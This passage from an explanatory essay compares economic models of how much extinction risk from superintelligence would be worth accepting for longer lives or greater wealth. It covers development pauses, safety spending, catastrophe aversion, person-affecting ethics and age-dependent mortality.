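The last complication is that people may value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. Bostrom uses γ for how quickly extra life-years lose value, whereas Jones's γ applies to consumption. Health economists have found that the value people place on a life rises roughly with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom's middle case uses a power of 0.74, which corresponds to γ = 0.26. Doubling someone's life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so that person would risk immediate death for twice the years only if the chance of dying were below 40 percent.

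In the choice between launching now and never, this degree of caution would lower the 97 percent cutoff only to 93 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, it would lower the 44 percent cutoff to 35 percent. These reductions are modest because γ = 0.26 represents mild caution. The evidence for that value concerns ordinary lifespans. Nobody has measured how people weigh 40 years of life against 1,400, so applying the same γ to lives that long is an extrapolation.

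### Moving quickly, then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is a strong assumption. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly, change it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of the easier problems.

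In one scenario, the system exists today but nobody has deployed it yet. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. Bostrom finds that it is best not to pause if the starting risk is 1 percent, to pause for 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, for 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and for 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Each pause ends just as the risk starts to fall more slowly. The 1.3-year pause cuts the risk roughly in half, from 20 percent to 10.5 percent or from 50 percent to 26 percent.

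If the best safety research has to wait for the real system, that is also a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety work lowers it by 10 percent a year until it is built. People who cannot speed up development should pause for 3.6 months once the system exists and launch after 5.3 years, at a risk of about 8 percent. If they could have the system immediately, they should pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5 percent. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the system quickly, then take time before deploying it widely.

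In that example, speeding up brings the launch forward by four years and adds about 2 percentage points of extinction risk. At Bostrom's mortality rate, about 10 percent of people would die in those four years, so the trade looks clearly worthwhile. At the actual death rate, only about 3 percent would die, which is much closer to the added risk. The calculation also assumes that the only drawback of speed is lost research time. If rushing left researchers less prepared to use the final pause, risk would fall more slowly during the pause, and speeding up could easily be a mistake.

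*Swift to harbor* also requires development before the pause to be reasonably safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), weaker systems can also cause a catastrophe, so a late pause leaves the earlier stages unprotected. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons learned late have less time to become obsolete. But these advantages can be too small to justify the risk of the earlier stages, and a late pause can itself be hazardous. In one worked example, the best time to pause is when AI becomes able to automate coding, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15 percent. Whether to pause early or late thus depends on how much of the danger comes before the final system.

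### Testing before launch

Bostrom also considers a case in which the decision-maker no longer knows the risk exactly. When the system first exists, its risk is one of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 95 percent risk nearly always fails, while one with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but are poor at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

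With testing, decision-makers can launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than commit to a fixed launch date. In the scenario where the system is available today and medium-term progress is 5 percent a year, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If medium-term progress is 10 percent a year, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected welfare rises by about 3 percent or more in both scenarios, because people avoid long waits for systems that turn out to be fairly safe. These gains depend on decision-makers being willing to delay when a system fails its tests.

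Any pause also has to be possible in practice. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months would cover little more than the initial period of rapid safety progress in the model. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that it would become permanent or push development into secret military projects or less cooperative countries. The model doesn't include these risks.

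Changes in medicine would also affect the best length of a pause. If cures arrived without superintelligence, fewer people would die before the launch, so waiting would do less harm.

### Pauses when AI only makes people richer

In a post that summarizes and extends *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) adds pauses to Jones's first model, in which people choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth. AI does not extend lives in this version, so a pause causes no additional deaths and only delays the time when people become richer.

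Houlden first assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, whereas Jones's first model assumes no growth. This makes the AI less valuable. The optimal length of time to run it changes most when utility is close to logarithmic, falling from 37 years to 15.

Houlden next considers a six-month pause before an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. He assumes that the pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if the curvature of utility is low and either people discount the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The biggest gain is 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, the pause reduces welfare by around 0.4 percent.

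High curvature counts against a pause, even though it makes people less willing to risk their lives for wealth. People with high curvature would run the AI for only a short time, or not at all, so they would face the yearly risk for fewer years and gain less from lowering it.

Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause, and a table in the original post gives 5 or 13 years in some cases and zero in many others. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that, because of an error, the code behind the table had found local optima instead of the best pause overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases listed in the update. The uncorrected table remains in the post, and its pause lengths, including the zeros, are unreliable. The results for a six-month pause come from a separate calculation not covered by the correction.

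### Paying for a lower risk

People can also spend more on safety research instead of just giving it more time. In Bostrom's timing model, if the starting risk is 20 percent and extra resources raise safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year, the best wait before launch grows from 8 months to 2.6 years, but the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch rises from 80 to 91 percent.

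Jones estimates how much such research would be worth to people now alive. The model takes it for granted that AI will arrive, with a single moment of danger about ten years from now. Until then, people can spend part of their income on making it safer. If each person spends x, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αx)

where δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part.

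Jones sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million for someone with 40 years left to live, so $7.5 million remains after ten years. After discounting, this is about 120 times yearly consumption per person. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.5 percent of 120 years of consumption, or 60 percent of one year's. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

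In the main case, the best amount to spend on reducing extinction risk is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent if the value of life is only $5 million or the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

These figures depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending can remove from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is best in 65 percent of the simulations, and the average best amount is 8.1 percent of GDP. If the starting risk can be as high as 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent is best in 86.5 percent of them.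 The conclusion therefore holds under many assumptions, but the simulations don't test which assumptions are true, and the ranges for effectiveness come from judgment rather than measurements of past safety research.

Even the first dollar spent on reducing the risk costs more than it is worth if the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years before the danger, and the value of removing that risk in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the starting risk were 1 percent but the spending were only a fifth as effective.

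Health gains from AI can make a large risk of extinction better than never having AI, but they also justify spending more to reduce that risk, because extinction destroys more years when lives are longer. Jones uses the upper value of $15 million partly to represent such gains, which raises the best amount to spend from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP in the main case.

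## Whether deaths from disease and deaths in an extinction count the same

The high cutoffs in the health models depend on the moral premise that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is just as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million either way. But only the first case could end humanity, since 7.2 billion people survive in the second.

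The argument for counting the deaths the same starts with one person, who does not know who the victims would be. Whether disease will kill 10 percent of people or there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, that person has a 10 percent chance of dying and would lose the same years of life. If the two prospects are equally bad for each person, and the harm to the world is just the sum of the harms to the people in it, then they are equally bad for the world. Jones gives this reasoning at the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, but notes that many people instinctively reject the symmetry and that rejecting it could lower the cutoffs for tolerable risk.

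If a planner counts the loss from extinction k times as heavily as the same loss from ordinary deaths, the cutoff for tolerable risk is divided by k. Jones's cutoff of 25 percent for halved mortality falls to 12.5 percent if k is 2, and to 2.5 percent if k is 10. Doubts about whether the two losses count the same can therefore matter as much as doubts about the discount rate.

The argument about one person covers only people already alive. Jones's planner also counts later generations, and the equivalence still holds in that model, but only because births are a fixed share of the population. If a tenth of people died today, every later generation would be a tenth smaller, so total welfare would fall by 10 percent, the same as the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction. Real populations can recover from losing a tenth of their people, but not from extinction. If the population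 grew half a percentage point a year faster than before, it would make up the loss in about 21 years. A planner who counts future people therefore has a reason to reject the premise even if every living person is indifferent between the two risks.

### Having children as a hedge

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a similar point about families. In its model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of extinction. The paper calculates how much different decision-makers would discount next year's consumption because of these two risks alone.

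A purely selfish person multiplies the value of the future by (1 − m)(1 − M), where m is the risk of ordinary death and M is the risk of extinction, so the two risks count the same. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants also counts births, so the factor becomes (1 − m)(1 − M)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, (1 − m) and (1 + b) cancel and only the extinction risk remains. Growiec and Prettner also consider the interests of a gene, for which a birth makes up for only part of a death because a child carries half of each parent's genes.

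The table applies their formulas to a population of constant size, assuming for illustration that ordinary mortality is 1 percent a year and extinction risk is 0.1 percent.

| Whose interests count | Discount factor | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − m)(1 − M) | 1.1% |
| A family line | 1 − M | 0.1% |
| A gene, if a birth offsets half a death | (1 − M)(1 − m)^0.5 | 0.6% |

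If only the family line matters and its size stays constant, halving ordinary mortality is worth nothing, and the cutoff for an AI that only improves health falls from 25 percent to zero. This is too strong as a moral conclusion because it implies that a death does no harm as long as a newborn lives the number of years that the dead person lost. Children keep a family from dying out, but they do not give a dead parent more years. Someone who cares about both people and their families would choose a cutoff between zero and 25 percent.

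Evolution may explain why shared risks seem worse. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argued in 2010, in a passage Growiec and Prettner quote, that natural selection should favor greater aversion to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike people separately. Suppose each parent in a lineage reproduces alone and has either one child or three, with equal probability. If each parent's luck is separate, the lineage averages two children per parent and grows 1,024-fold in ten generations. If all parents in a generation share the same luck, five good generations and five bad ones produce only 243-fold growth. And if bad luck means no children, the lineage with shared luck dies out in its first bad generation, while a large lineage with separate luck keeps growing.

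This does not hold for every shared risk. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) find conditions under which shared variation in births at young ages speeds up population growth, while the same variation at older ages slows it. Extinction is a simpler case, because no later generation can make up for it. But explaining why people evolved to dread shared risks does not show that the dread is justified.

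In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight society puts on extinction would add to the discount rate, and they test several rates. This works for an extinction risk that recurs every year. In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption, before any discounting, so the extra weight has to apply to the risk itself, as k does above.

### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

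Public safety researchers call the instinct that Jones mentions catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths when the expected number is the same. A catastrophe-averse planner would rather lose 10 percent of people for certain than run a 10 percent risk of losing everyone.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a problem that will certainly kill 200 people with one that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. Sunstein would give priority to the second problem, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

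The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example that supports the opposite view. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, they will either all die or all survive. Each person has a 25 percent chance of dying in both cases, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others. Schelling thought that society should let the family fly together.

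Extinction would likewise leave nobody to grieve. But when a family dies, other people can still finish what its members started or benefit from what they left behind. Schelling's example shows that a shared fate can be better for the people who share it, but it is little help in judging a case in which nobody else remains.

Surveys give limited support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's review, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In one set of experiments, at least 70 percent of people chose a gamble over a certain loss of life, across a wide range of death tolls and probabilities. Wording can also reverse people's answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about programs to fight a disease threatening 600 people, 78 percent preferred the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but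 72 percent preferred the certain outcome when they were described as lives saved.

These results are weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and every scenario left most of humanity alive. People who choose a gamble may be hoping that nobody will die, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is 600 deaths. They might choose differently if the worst outcome were human extinction.

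A concern for fairness can also conflict with catastrophe aversion. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who prefers to spread risk evenly between people must also prefer some gambles with lives to a certain loss. Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe. It would be fairer to give each of them an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25 percent chance that both die, which was impossible before.

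Most people given a similar choice in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* preferred to avoid the catastrophe. Keeney's proof also assumes that individual risks are independent. According to *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, this makes it a poor guide to real catastrophes. That paper extends the result to linked risks and finds conditions under which more equality and more correlation together make a situation more catastrophic. Extinction is the extreme case of correlation, since either everyone dies or nobody does.

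*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes fairness in the risks people face beforehand from fairness in who eventually dies. A 10 percent risk of extinction and a random lottery that kills 10 percent of people are equally fair beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of dying. The lottery's outcome is less equal, because some people die and others live, whereas the extinction risk kills either everyone or no one. A planner who cared only about equal outcomes would therefore prefer the extinction risk. But if extinction happens, the outcome is equal only because no one survives, which is hard to see as an improvement.

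### Killing 97 percent of people so that the rest live longer

In his simplest model, Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below about 97 percent. He adds in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, to cover cases in which superintelligence kills only some people. However, a reader used this footnote in an online discussion to argue against the whole approach.

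If the risk can be treated as the share of the population that dies, the same formula applies to a plan that kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The plan averages 42 years per person alive at the start, compared with 40 if nobody does anything. The critic expects nearly everyone to find it abhorrent.

The critic then argues that a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse than the killing, because survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the killing to the gamble. The plan could also change to meet other objections. If it seems unfair, a lottery could choose the victims, and if it would break up families, the lottery could choose whole groups of relatives and friends. The critic accepts that the plan would still be horrible with these changes,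 but considers the gamble worse.

The objection also applies at risks well below 97 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work lowers it by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk has fallen to about 32 percent. The critic compares launching then to killing a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value. He also suggested that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the consequences are equally good. He pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would mind.

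The first reply is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the critic's point, because life expectancy alone then can't settle whether a launch is acceptable. The second reply points to a gap in the critic's argument. Much of the horror at the plan comes from the deliberate killing, and people can think an act is worse even when its outcome is better. But launching a system that one expects to kill everyone is also an act, so the distinction between killing and letting progress continue is a better defense for a bystander than for the people who launch the system.

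The outcomes are easier to compare if nobody causes the deaths in either case. Suppose one natural event has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, while another is certain to kill a random 97 percent of people, and any survivors of either live for 1,400 years. Each person's prospects are the same under both events. Anyone who prefers the second because humanity survives it rejects the premise that only individual chances of death matter.

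### Safety and speed when future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion about delay. He sums up the paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can, in theory, be best if they lower the risk of an existential catastrophe.

A delay uses up only part of humanity's future, while extinction destroys all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years once it has the technology. A delay of 1,000 years would use up one-millionth of that time. Even if those 1,000 years had no value, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. On the person-affecting view, a delay that long would be pointless because everyone alive today would die before it ended.

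Another of Bostrom's papers, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), claims, as Haggstrom quotes it, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This requires the future to contain at least 10^16 lives, more than a million for every person alive today. If the future is that large, faster cures for people now alive matter much less than a tiny improvement in safety. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that it would be worrying if politicians took the claim literally, and now has the same worry about Bostrom's new paper, which leans toward faster cures for people now alive.

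Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future accepts less extinction risk, as this argument implies, only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. The table shows Jones's cutoffs for AI that brings infinite consumption, at the usual effective discount rate of 1 percent and at −0.45 percent.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | r = 1%, mortality unchanged | r = 1%, mortality halved | r = −0.45%, mortality unchanged | r = −0.45%, mortality halved |
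|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk by more than half if AI brings only wealth, but triples it if AI also halves mortality.

A negative r means the birth rate is higher than the rate of time preference. For example, the birth rate could be 1 percent and the rate of time preference 0.55 percent. Without AI, mortality is also 1 percent, so the population stays constant and the planner discounts its welfare by 0.55 percent a year. With AI, mortality falls to 0.5 percent and the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever, which almost cancels the discounting. The discounted years of life for each person alive at the start, 1/(r + m), rise from about 182 to 2,000. The mortality-only cutoff is therefore 0.5/0.55, or 91 percent.

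Very little of this gain goes to anyone alive today. About 61 percent of the 2,000 discounted years lie more than 1,000 years in the future, by which time the population would have grown 148-fold, to over a trillion people. After 2,000 years it would have passed 170 trillion. As r gets closer to −0.5 percent, the welfare total with AI becomes infinite while the total without it stays finite, so the cutoff approaches 100 percent. This endless population growth, more than the benefit of a longer life, pushes the cutoff above 90 percent.

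The highest tolerable risk can be large even if the population does not grow forever. In Jones's example with a constant number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, although this is much lower than 91 percent.

Both of Jones's results compare AI now with AI never. Refusing the AI means that every future generation goes without the longer lives, so the more those generations count, the more a refusal costs. *Astronomical Waste* is about delay, in which later generations still get the benefits. To see how much this matters, suppose the same halving of mortality would arrive safely T years later, from ordinary medicine or a safer AI. If consumption is constant, the highest acceptable risk for having it now is

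δ* = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0) × [1 − e^(−(r + m0)T)]

The first part is the mortality-only cutoff and the second reduces it to account for the later benefits.

| When the same health gains would otherwise arrive | Cutoff at r = 1% | Cutoff at r = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.0% | 90.9% |
| In 100 years | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| In 50 years | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| In 10 years | 4.5% | 4.9% |

For a ten-year delay, the cutoff is about 5 percent at either discount rate. This is roughly ten times the half a percent of people whom AI would save each year. Nearly all of the 91 percent came from assuming that people who turned down the AI would never get longer lives by other means.

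A planner who gives so much weight to the future still accepts a risk as high as 4.9 percent because, with a fixed birth rate, a ten-year delay leaves the population about 5 percent smaller at every later date. In the example with a constant number of births, a delay does no lasting damage, and if humanity lasted a million years, a planner would accept a risk of only about one in 40,000 to get the longer lives 50 years sooner. The impersonal case for accepting extinction risk therefore depends on whether delay permanently reduces the number of people who will live. Delay does not do this if limited space or resources eventually cap the population, and in that case the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies to health gains too.

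### Whether to count only people alive today

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper also object to its person-affecting starting point. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of using this restriction to deflect complaints about reckless advice, since he can reply that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Another critic, in the online discussion of the paper, expected people to quote its surgery metaphor as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it.

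Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view that combines several moral theories. According to the introduction to the online version, the analysis of the impersonal view "might never get done".

Haggstrom's more substantial complaint is that people care about more than how long and how well they will live. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but expects it roughly to cancel out, since an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person might want an earlier one for a grandparent's. Haggstrom points out that this covers only people who already exist. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and no opposite wish cancels that one. Bostrom mentions such preferences in a footnote but does not include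 them in the models.

Haggstrom also thinks that if the average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking to live to 1,000, they would reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. This is a guess, since Haggstrom cites no survey. If people did reject the question, it would be hard to tell whether they object to the risk, doubt the benefit or think that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives.

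In the same discussion, Bostrom defended the restriction by saying that governments use a narrower one, because voters and politicians give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now and not much more to living people in other countries. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and hundreds of years ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend much less on these than on the present population, and that public debt may even make their net contribution to future generations negative.

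Spending patterns do suggest that governments discount future people heavily, but caring less about future people than present ones is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic gave a better example than spending, in which everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. On a person-affecting view that counts only welfare, nothing bad would have happened, provided that people did not mind being childless. The critic expects almost any politician to call it a catastrophe.

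A person-affecting calculation could include this concern by counting existing people's wish for humanity to survive, as another participant in the discussion suggested. If a person values humanity's survival at V, both options include V as long as humanity survives, and the cutoff becomes

δ* = (U1 − U0) / (U1 + V)

where U0 and U1 are the value of the person's own remaining life without and with AI. The table applies this to three of the earlier cases. If V equals U0, the person would be just willing to die to prevent humanity from ending after their own natural death. If V is ten times U0, the person would be willing to die to lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points.

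| Case | V = 0 | V = U0 | V = 10 × U0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality halved from 1%, 1% discount rate | 25.0% | 14.3% | 2.9% |
| Life expectancy raised from 40 to 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44.2% | 28.3% | 6.7% |
| Life expectancy raised from 40 to 1,400 years, no discounting | 97.1% | 94.4% | 75.6% |

With discounting, a strong wish for humanity to survive lowers the cutoff to a few percent, even though the calculation still counts only people alive today. Without discounting, the cutoff stays above 75 percent because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain. In the discounted cases, then, counting only existing people matters less than assuming that they care only about their own lives.

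Counting only existing people also raises the question of who will exist at launch. The critic who raised the 97 percent objection worried that a planner who repeated Bostrom's timing calculation every year would always find the same reason to wait. That would not happen in the model, because the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. But Bostrom sees a similar danger in practice. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never happen.

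## How much AI could reduce mortality, and how soon

Jones assumes that AI halves a death rate of 1 percent a year, and Bostrom assumes that it cuts mortality by 97 percent. Neither derives his figure from medical evidence, although the high cutoffs for tolerable risk depend on these figures. Both also assume that people of every age face the same death rate, which greatly exaggerates how many years of life a given cut in mortality would add.

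### Death rates that climb with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this pattern to US men in 2010–2019 and estimates the yearly death rate at age x as

m(x) = 0.000058 × e^(0.085x)

Under the formula, a man's annual death rate is 0.17 percent at age 40, 1.5 percent at 65 and 5.2 percent at 80. The rate doubles about every eight years, the same pace that *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives for humans in general. Halving the rate at every age therefore gives each man the death rate of someone about eight years younger and adds about eight years to his life. Life expectancy at birth rises from 79 years to 87. In Jones's model, the same cut raises it from 100 years to 200.

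Demographers describe this difference with Keyfitz's entropy. *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* (Su and Canudas-Romo, 2024) defines it as the average years of life lost at death, divided by life expectancy. It is 1 if death rates are equal at all ages and 0 if everyone dies at the same age. It also measures how strongly life expectancy responds to changes in mortality. For example, *Investigating regional excess mortality during 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* multiplies the percentage rise in deaths by entropy and by life expectancy to estimate how much life expectancy Latin American countries lost.

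The formula for US men implies an entropy of about 0.15. The true figure is slightly higher because the formula leaves out some deaths in infancy and early adulthood. At 0.15, cutting every death rate by 1 percent would raise life expectancy by 0.15 percent, or about six weeks. In Jones's model, where entropy is 1, the same cut would add a year.

The table shows the formula's risk cutoffs for a 40-year-old US man, who has about 40 years left, under several changes in mortality. Like the mortality-only cutoff, these cutoffs assume that AI brings no other benefit.

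| Change in death rates | Years left | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter lower at every age | 43 | 7% | 6% |
| Halved at every age | 48 | 16% | 13% |
| Three-quarters lower at every age | 56 | 28% | 23% |
| Climb half as fast from now on | 65 | 39% | 30% |
| Stop climbing | 575 | 93% | 62% |

At Jones's discount rate, halving this man's death rate justifies a risk of 13 percent. To justify a risk of 25 percent, AI would have to cut his death rate by nearly 80 percent at every age.

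The cutoff also depends on a person's age. With a 1 percent discount rate, halving mortality justifies an extinction risk of up to 9 percent for a man of 20, 23 percent for a man of 65 and 31 percent for a man of 80. The older men gain fewer years, but they gain them sooner and would lose fewer years to extinction.

The correction is even larger in Jones's example with a constant number of births and no discounting, where the cutoff was 50 percent. If halving death rates raises life expectancy only from 79 years to 87, the population grows by a tenth and the cutoff falls to about 9 percent.

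### Curing diseases and slowing aging

Someone cured of cancer at 75 still has the heart, lungs and brain of a 75-year-old, and will probably die of something else before long. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would give US men only a little more than three extra years. Cures for several major diseases would add up, but under the formula, doubling life expectancy at birth from 79 years to 158 by lowering death rates equally at all ages would require cutting them about 800-fold.

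Slowing aging itself would extend life much more. *Hacking Aging* points out that rates of cancer, stroke and other diseases double with age about as quickly as the death rate, and argues that a single process could plausibly drive them all. Slowing that process would postpone all of these diseases. If the 40-year-old's death rate rose half as fast from now on, he would gain 25 years, three times the gain from halving his death rate at every age.

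Bostrom goes further by assuming that people of all ages get and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would require medicine to reverse aging that has already happened. The 97 percent cutoff therefore depends on rejuvenation and would not follow from even very good treatments for cancer and heart disease.

Past medical progress has mostly been of the less valuable kind, which lowers death rates less at older ages. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality*, fitted lines to death rates between ages 30 and 80 in 241 countries and regions. Where mortality starts lower, it tends to rise faster with age, and the lines for different populations meet at about age 94.5. Estimates from before the 1960s put the meeting point at about 95, so decades of falling mortality have hardly moved it. If AI halved a man's death rate at 40 but left it unchanged at 94.5,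 he would gain three years, instead of the eight he would gain if it were halved at every age. His cutoff for tolerable catastrophe risk would then be 6 percent with a 1 percent discount rate.

There is also evidence that this pattern can change. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* studies 19 industrialized countries and estimates the age at which each generation's death rate reaches an assumed plateau. That age did not rise for most of the period, but it rose by about five years for people born early in the second half of the 19th century, and a larger rise is under way among those born between 1910 and 1950. The paper concludes that the maximum length of life is not fixed. But a shift of a few years over several decades is far from proof that medicine can stop aging.

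### Forecasts of faster medical progress

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei expects that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argues that another doubling of life expectancy would be in line with the trend, because it nearly doubled in the 20th century.

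A century of progress at the recent pace would add much less to life expectancy. According to *Changes in life expectancy and life span equality during the COVID-19 epidemic* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026), life expectancy in Japan would have risen from 84.5 years in 2019 to 85.0 in 2022 if the average trend of the ten years to 2019 had continued. (It actually fell to 84.1.) That trend is about one-sixth of a year per calendar year, which would add 8 years of life over fifty years and 17 over a hundred. Under the formula for US men, these gains are equivalent to cutting death rates by half and by about three-quarters, respectively.

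The first part of Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without the second, a lifespan of 150. Much of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing childhood deaths, and rich countries have few of those left to prevent. Reaching 150 would require a way to slow aging, not just faster progress of the present kind. If lifespans did reach 150, a 40-year-old could expect another 110 years, and the cutoff for tolerable catastrophe risk would be about 64 percent before discounting.

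Several researchers who study aging think lifespans like that are unlikely. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined countries with long-lived populations in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They found that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). They expect at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would start to slow early this century.

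The study makes an exception for treatments that substantially slow biological aging, which are what the optimists expect. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, published by Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer lives, replies that medicine has until now treated the symptoms of aging, so its record is weak evidence of what treatments aimed at the causes could do. This is a fair objection to extrapolating the trend, but the site also concedes that such treatments are not yet widely used in clinics, so they have no record of success to extrapolate either.

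Other doubts are about the biology. One candidate treatment is cellular reprogramming, which tries to return adult cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include an expert in cancer cell biology, questions whether this or any other prominent proposal could let people live as long as they like. It argues that because the body is so interconnected, stopping aging without serious side effects would be extremely hard.

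The disagreement over how much medicine can extend life predates modern AI. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair suggested that medicine could lengthen human life by only about 30 percent. The bioethicist Leon Kass answered that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey sided with him. Even a 30 percent increase would raise life expectancy from 79 years to about 103, a gain three times as large as that from halving every death rate.

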